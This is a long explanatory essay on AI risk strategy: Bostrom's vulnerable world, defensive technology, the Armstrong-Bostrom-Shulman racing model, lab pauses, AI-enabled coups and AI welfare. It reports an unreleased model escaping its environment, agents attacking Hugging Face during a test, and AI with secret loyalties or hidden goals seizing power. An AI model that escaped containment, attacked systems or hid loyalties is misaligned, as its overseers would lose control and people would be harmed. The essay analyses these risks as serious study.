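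Changing the order in which technologies arrive doesn't help with an invention if there is no protection against it, substitute for it or safe version of it. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have never drawn one, but Bostrom credits this to luck, since they can't un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons happen to require rare materials and large plants. If physics had allowed a chain reaction from household ingredients, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city.

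Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably stop states from harming each other, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

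| Vulnerability | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can carry it out | "Easy nukes" |
| Type 2a | Powerful states can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| Type 2b | Very many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is ruinous | A much worse form of global warming |
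| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger and causes ruin by accident | A physics experiment that sets off an unforeseen reaction |

Bostrom considered whether people could restrict technology or change people's motives, and found both too limited to rely on. If everyone on Earth were a potential mass murderer, dissuading 99.9% of them would still leave eight million, and any realistic count would still leave far too many. He argued that very effective preventive policing, together with strong global governance, would stabilise the world in general. To show what the policing might involve, he described a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would upload recordings continuously, software would interpret them, and an officer would look at anything suspicious.

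Bostrom said the hypothesis gives one reason in favour of such powers, which people have to weigh against other considerations, including the danger that a tyrant would use them. He did not recommend building this system or claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball. But the surveillance would have to be running before anyone drew one, so people would live under it without knowing whether they needed it. Whether a small group of thinkers should draw up such plans at all is a question about democracy. Bostrom had already listed surveillance in 2002 among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

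### Which technologies are defensive?

That disagreement is an example of Nielsen's main complaint. Supporters often shorten the policy to "work on defence before offence", but he has found that well-informed people confidently disagree about which technologies are defensive. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help people keep up with intelligent machines. Others said they are obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to control people.

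In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles. Each superpower refrained from attacking because the other could strike back. If the United States could block a Soviet reply, it could attack first more safely, and the Soviet Union might act rashly before the shield was ready. The same shield could therefore raise the risk of war or not, depending on what the other side expected. Nielsen makes a similar point about geoengineering. Some people see it as protection against climate change, but Bostrom had used one form of it, which would let a lone individual alter the climate, as an example of what not to develop.

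A forum post, *Safety regulators*, lists five senses in which people have discussed the idea, including the ratio between two rates of progress and the rule that safe technology should come first. A favorable ratio does not guarantee that order. If safety research advances twice as fast as the dangerous research but has four times as far to go, it will still finish later.

Nielsen doubts that the category is defined well enough to be useful for new technologies, though it works for fire-resistant building materials. He concludes that several independent evaluators should keep reassessing whether a project reduces risk. His notes also help to show that deliberate effort is most needed when harm falls on strangers or takes decades to appear, because customers then don't demand protection and the market supplies too little. By contrast, when three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets,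 crashed in their first year, passengers could see the danger, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

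It can be hard to tell which research will matter. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw nothing important in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. A charity's grant committee can also miss important uses of research. Even when a safeguard exists, the people meant to use it may resist. The United States began adding locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use, but the armed forces resented them and were slow to fit them. Sandberg cites a claim that officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

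The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a survey published in *UCLA Law Review*, finds that societies have managed risks more easily when they understood how the harm would occur, even if the technology was new, and when the risk came from the research itself rather than from products in use. Work that makes a virus more transmissible fits both descriptions. Advanced AI fits them less well, since people disagree about how it would cause a catastrophe and many of the feared harms come from systems in wide use.

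Late action can still help. Coal and oil were already entrenched when solar power became cheap. Sandbrink and colleagues argued in 2022 that their approach may be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, because decisions will often be wrong. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, revisit his work as a guide to responsible innovation. Collingridge's advice is hard to apply to existential risk, where the mistake that matters most is irreversible.

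### Safety work that made a better product

In AI the danger and the protection may be linked, whereas the opening example assumed that people could speed up or delay each one separately. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the AI was then trained to get high scores from that model. With about 900 such choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code.

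The researchers wanted a way to give machines goals that people can recognise but cannot write down, which is part of the alignment problem. Their method also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which used a similar method, was released that November and started a commercial race.

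Critics concluded that people worried about AI had removed one of the main obstacles to selling it. Nielsen and many others think it plausible that some alignment and safety work has brought superintelligence closer and may have done harm. In January 2023, Christiano defended the research as the simplest serious attempt at the problem and a basis for more ambitious methods. He thought safety researchers had done little to speed up the field because they were a small part of it, and that companies would have found the technique soon enough because they needed it. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden what the models could do and left people less prepared when the change came.

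If companies would have developed the method anyway, Christiano and his colleagues deserve little blame for speeding up AI, but they deserve less credit for making it safer. Their best remaining claim is that safety researchers learned something by developing it first. The work reduced the gap only if it brought reliable alignment forward by more than it brought dangerous AI forward, and nobody has measured either. The commercial effect was visible within months. A funder considering similar work could first ask whether companies would pay for it themselves, because if they would, a donation is likely to add little except speed.

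### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wanted protection that did not put a government or company in charge of everyone. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023) he called his approach d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the *d* could also stand for decentralisation and democracy. He favoured tools that individuals and small groups could use to protect themselves, such as cleaner indoor air against infections, software that is much harder to break into, and systems that let users check misleading claims together. These tools would make an attack less likely to succeed whoever attempted it, whereas Bostrom's policing would involve watching everyone to stop the few who are dangerous.

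This avoids the risk that whoever runs the defences becomes the danger, but it depends on defence being physically possible and cheap. Filters can remove a virus from the air without anyone knowing who released it, but no household device would have protected a city against the easily made nuclear weapons Bostrom imagines. Defences can also move harm onto other people. *Thinking Out Loud*, an informal post, gives the examples of heavy cars, which protect their own passengers but endanger people in smaller ones, and flood barriers that worsen erosion next door. Another post, *Beyond Defensive Technology*, raises the possibility of technologies that work only when someone is using them for defence, which would remove much of the ambiguity if anyone could build them.

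Buterin revised his position in January 2025, partly because very capable AI might arrive before the defences did. He proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. In case that proved too weak, he also suggested a central but narrow control, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from three international bodies, which could authorise all the chips or none. In July 2025 he returned to defence in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI eventually kills humanity with engineered diseases. He objected that it gave the AI extraordinary new tools while the defenders barely improved theirs.

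Cryptography is now the clearest application. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption in use, and Sandberg describes the effort to replace that encryption before such a computer exists as a plain case of differential development. The US standards agency NIST issued its first standards for resistant encryption in August 2024 and chose a further algorithm as a backup in March 2025. This case is unusually favorable because mathematicians know exactly how the attack would work and the new encryption is of little use for attacking anyone. But someone can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the computer exists, so secrets that must be kept for decades need the new encryption long before then.

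In November 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company that aims to improve defences against engineered diseases as fast as AI improves. The company has to keep up with OpenAI's own models, among others. The investment can make the defences arrive sooner, but how much safer that makes people also depends on how quickly OpenAI builds its next model.

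## Should cautious people build dangerous AI, slow it or stop it?

People who feared advanced AI helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies now building it. They hoped to make the technology safer by taking part. Others with the same fears want companies to slow down whenever safety work falls behind, or want governments to stop development altogether. Much of the disagreement is about rivals, because less careful companies may carry on if a careful one stays out.

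### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from the research the grant would fund.

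Open Philanthropy thought that the few companies leading the field would be essential to safety research, both as places to do it and as a source of legitimacy. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the top candidates. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse. It wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to discuss such questions.

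The blogger Ben Hoffman was unconvinced. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was really getting an endorsement as a safety project. The two organisations also had close ties, as Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in Karnofsky's house.

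An anonymous commenter in the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that the effect of a single director is hard to establish. The commenter also called it a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. OpenAI did begin in 2015, before it received the grant. But Hoffman's complaint was about the endorsement, which could benefit OpenAI whether or not it needed the money.

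The limits of a board's power became clear on 17 November 2023, two years after Karnofsky had left. Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley was a trustee of one of the movement's main charities. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

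Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore poor evidence that cautious directors tried to stop a dangerous model. It is better evidence of how limited inside influence can be, because the directors could legally dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last once the staff and the main investor took his side.

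### Founding a more careful company

Amodei and several colleagues had already taken a different approach by then, leaving OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founding Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why. Amodei believed that the danger depends heavily on how carefully people build AI, so a company could reduce it by developing good safeguards and giving its competitors reasons to copy them. He calls this a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few people have named a practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

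Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that it works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this acceleration his main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that rivals copy Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence as well as its safety practices. Because he thinks even the best practices are badly inadequate, he doesn't think spreading them justifies encouraging rivals to pursue superintelligence.

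### How a race makes everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman written before either company existed, models why sensible competitors might neglect safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

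A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, so every team abandons them.

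Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But if it wins, its AI is more dangerous by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

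*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Extra rivals raise this chance because they make each team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from skipping precautions, while the advantage it gets from skipping them stays the same.

How much risk teams take depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up, who can overtake by giving up enough safety to close the gap. At maximum enmity, the runner-up will do so even if its own AI would almost certainly cause a disaster. To stay ahead, the leader must lower its own safety level to the size of its lead, so a leader ahead by 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

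The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues at maximum enmity.

| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *µ* = 10 | 5 teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

There are exceptions. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

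The model leads to some practical advice, such as building trust between teams or merging them. OpenAI similarly promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success and to help that project instead. But the teams in the model all have the same attitude to risk, so the model can't represent a company that enters the race because it is more careful than the others.

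### When a careful entrant does harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays out. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of leading, and when it leads the risk falls to 5%. That lowers the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points. In the other 70% of cases, another company leads and the added competition makes it hurry, which raises the risk to 12.5%. That adds 1.75 points. The overall risk is then 10.25%, so the careful company has done net harm by entering.

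Small changes reverse the result. The company does good if its chance of leading is above one in three. It also does good if its example makes rivals careful enough that its entry adds only one point of risk when it loses, which brings the overall risk to 9.2%. If another company would have taken its place and created the same hurry, the first company is not responsible for the 1.75 points.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real company. People who estimate them before founding one are likely to overrate their own carefulness and their chance of leading.

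### The case for slowing down

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, published the essay "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI". She thought people worried about AI had dismissed this option too easily. Societies had slowed other valuable technologies, she wrote, including nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering. In her view, slowing AI could begin without a world ban, because researchers could decline to do the most dangerous work and persuade others to do the same.

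Grace also questioned whether AI development was an arms race. In an arms race, a country that stays out while its rival continues ends up worse off. If the AI would probably kill everyone, including its builders, winning is worth very little and each side has a selfish reason to hold back. In the racing model's terms, very high enmity makes sense only for someone who thinks a rival's success would be about as bad as extinction.

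In an open letter three months later, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

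In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he expects researchers to learn far more from today's models. This is a good reason to spend extra time late rather than early, but it does not show that 2023 was too early to prepare. Laws and inspection methods take years to set up, and a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have nothing ready.

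*Coordinated Pausing* describes one way to prepare, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed a test, its developer would pause certain work, the others would hear about it and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The weakest version relies on public pressure. In stronger versions, developers agree among themselves to pause, or they accept the verdict of a shared auditor. In the strongest, the law requires them to test and pause. An agreement of this kind removes the disadvantage of being the only careful team, as long as every serious competitor joins and nobody cheats.

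### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to destroy a data centre used to break the ban. In early 2024 MIRI said its alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would focus on persuading governments to halt development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

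They argue that engineers do not design a modern AI's goals. Training produces a system that behaves well in the situations its makers test, but nobody can tell what it will pursue once it is powerful enough to ignore its makers. People would have no chance to recover from a first mistake with a machine far more capable than they are. If this is right, being more careful than one's rivals barely helps, and the weak point in the illustrative example is its assumption that a careful leader can get the risk down to 5%.

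Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first and that the benefits for medicine and reducing poverty are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build AI safely or how the company would discover that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei would, his disagreement with MIRI is about enforcement. Otherwise, he must think the benefits are worth the remaining risk even without a race.

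### The companies call for a slower pace

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits the racing model, in which a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. It also weakens the argument for founding a careful company, since the founders had hoped that Anthropic's restraint would spread to its rivals.

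In a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. The next month, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). By September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

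Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that month. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

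According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, but the two governments that mattered most did not. Trump refused to slow down, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That accusation had some basis, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States would not lose its lead. Withholding chips may keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, but it also makes China less likely to join one.

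Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. His objection was that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it should not be the one to set the pace. Limits that freeze the current order would suit the company in front. (Whether the calls were part of an organised campaign is a separate question.)

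On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of his essay, which outlines a law. The table compares three of the law's provisions with what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Details of the law come from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Subject | The proposed law | Anthropic's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a much more capable model may help build its successor | 60 to 90 days at first, except for safety work | 14 days |
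| Outside evaluators | Access like an employee's at every leading company | Six researchers from the testing organisation METR since mid-October |
| Models whose abilities outgrow their safeguards | An agency blocks training or use above set thresholds | Training of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, to January |

Amodei said the 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But he presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, so the company can drop them, as it dropped its earlier promise. Mowshowitz says evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay.

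OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. The company wants limits, revised over time, on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on it. In the racing model, publishing such figures usually makes teams less careful because they can see how close their rivals are. But companies can't agree on a threshold without a common measure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes the company as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future.

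Supporters of a halt want it to be compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. In Punto Informatico's view, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law on AI development more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### Would others have built it anyway?

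The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) was early to accuse effective altruists of speeding up AI, writing in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. *The Economist* made a narrower claim in an October 2026 leader, also published in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. It argued that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, and that by adding laboratories, and so competition, they "have probably accelerated AI's progress".

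Ideas may have done more than grants to speed up AI development. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Karnofsky has said that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

The usual defence is that somebody else would have built the same systems. Google's researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and the company had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT existed. But Google had not released it to the general public, and hurried out a rival within months of ChatGPT's success. Chatbots were probably coming anyway, but OpenAI seems to have made the commercial race start sooner. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Its restraint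 did not delay the race for long, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Whether these companies did harm by speeding up AI development depends partly on which period they shortened. If they moved the whole schedule forward by a year, people lost a year of preparation when there were no powerful models to study yet, and Amodei thinks that year was worth little. If competition shortened the time between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones, people lost the time he considers most valuable.

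Internal records could help show which happened. Comparing Google's budgets and release plans from before and after November 2022 would show how much ChatGPT changed them, and the same comparison at OpenAI before and after Claude's release would help isolate Anthropic's effect. The calculation also depends on whether safety practices spread. OpenAI and DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, but the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its 2023 summit. OpenAI's quick promise to admit outside evaluators in September 2026 is clearer evidence of imitation. A better test would be whether rivals copy something that slows them down, such as the wait before using a new model to build the next.

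The recent pauses are another test of how much one company affects the pace of AI development. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down and the most advanced models still appear on schedule, one company makes little difference. That would support the claim that others would have built AI anyway, but it would also mean that a company achieves little by pausing alone. If progress slows noticeably, a single company's restraint is valuable, and its earlier decision to compete probably sped up development. Anthropic's six-week delay is probably too short to tell, since release dates can easily shift that much for other reasons.

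## If AI can be controlled, who should control it, and for what?

Even if AI companies slow down and use the extra time to solve alignment, a dictator could use aligned AI to police a population exactly as he wanted. Some effective altruists therefore study who would give aligned AI its orders, whether later generations could undo those orders, and whether the AI would have interests of its own.

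Bostrom's idea of existential risk was never limited to extinction, so it left room for these questions. But many people who expected superintelligence thought that if alignment failed, humanity would lose everything, and if it succeeded, AI would solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this the "all or nothing" view and argue against it.

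### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of new technology to arrive in less than a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort will grow far faster.

To show what this would be like, they imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Technology would develop ten times as fast, but people would think at the same speed as now and legislatures would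 follow their usual schedules.

Many decisions would therefore come at once. Besides AI takeover, MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons, claims to resources in space and machines that can persuade people of almost anything. They calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold an insect-sized armed drone for every person in the world.

They accept that aligned superintelligence could help with much of this, but some of the problems will arrive before it does. Some solutions also work only in advance. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will lead, but a country that is already ahead has less reason to sign. The urgency of all this depends on the forecast of very fast progress. If change is slower, people will have more time to learn from their mistakes.

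### Seizing power with obedient machines

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and they can refuse an order or change sides. AI could remove this check, according to "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, and those systems might pass it on to later ones they help build, including systems that armies buy. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to make plans and develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

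Better alignment makes some plans to seize power easier, because a perfectly obedient system will never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Davidson and his colleagues wanted developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and make sure that no individual has sole access to the most powerful capabilities. Anthropic adopted part of this in the "constitution" it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the document does not cover all of the company's specialised models, and the company could train a new model without the rule. Outside checks on the people who train the models are therefore at least as important as the rule.

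Anyone planning such a coup would also have to trust the AI to hand over the power it had seized. If the AI were secretly misaligned, the plotters would have given it a chance to take over for itself. Checks for hidden goals would help prevent both human coups and AI takeover.

Giving more people access to advanced AI is hard to reconcile with other precautions. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share data centres and the chip supply chain, and many parties to have access to the most advanced AI. This would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also let more groups build a catastrophic weapon or compete by neglecting safety. MacAskill has since argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any one country or company building it alone. Its members could watch each other, though the countries left out would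 still have reason to race to build their own.

One country could also become dominant without a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example in which growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*². If one country is one unit of time ahead of another, its economy is larger by a factor of *e* raised to the power 2*t* + 1, which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the same head start would leave the ratio between the two economies unchanged.

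### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but also have influence because nothing works without their labour. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

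In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, that money will go to others, and companies will make what they want instead. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to give them less say, and states that live on taxes from AI companies might do the same. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities, but ideas that spread among machines would not have that limit.

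Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome they describe, people grow richer but have less and less control over the economy's direction. In the worst, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. All this could happen while each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues consider aligning individual systems "not sufficient". They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

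People might notice the change and organise against it, perhaps with the help of their own aligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, because companies and countries that keep people in charge would lose to those that don't, and the winners could spend their profits on lobbying. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in their scenario only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, political movements and conflict. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could set off such a conflict before the AI exists, and he calls this a "social singularity".

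Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, so the disagreement is about how strong it would be. Oil states are useful evidence. Several have denied their citizens a real vote for generations, but Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that AI profits need not destroy democracy if strong institutions are already in place. However, Norway's government still needed Norwegian workers and soldiers, and a government with capable enough AI might not need its citizens for either role.

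### Values that nobody can change later

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that even the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, and that values later generations find appalling could have lasted much longer. Rulers eventually die, and their successors often have other ideas, but he feared that AI would let the people in power entrench their values almost permanently, which effective altruists call lock-in.

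MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI might help a regime last indefinitely. Constitutions and scriptures can last for centuries because people copy them unchanged, but each generation interprets them again. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies, so that the interpretation would never change either. If that regime governed the whole world, it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it.

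Perfectly loyal AI could also prevent wars. Two countries could program their automated armies to obey a peace treaty, which would solve the problem that neither trusts the other to keep its word. But the armies might go on enforcing the treaty after both countries regretted it. An expiry date would reduce this danger, but each side could then prepare for the day the treaty ends.

### What would people owe to an AI?

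People could easily make mistakes in how they treat AI systems themselves, and those mistakes could be hard to reverse. If a system has moral status, its interests count for its own sake, not only because its owner cares about them. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argued that some systems might realistically be conscious in the near future, or might have a strong form of agency, with something like beliefs and desires that guide their plans. Either could be enough for moral status. They did not claim that any existing system had moral status, but they asked companies to acknowledge the question, assess their systems and prepare policies before the answer was known.

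Anthropic helped pay for the initial research, and Kyle Fish, one of the main contributors, went to work there on the subject. In April 2025 the company announced a research programme on "model welfare". That August it let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. In November it promised to keep, for as long as the company exists, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that year that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would campaign for its rights whether or not it felt anything.

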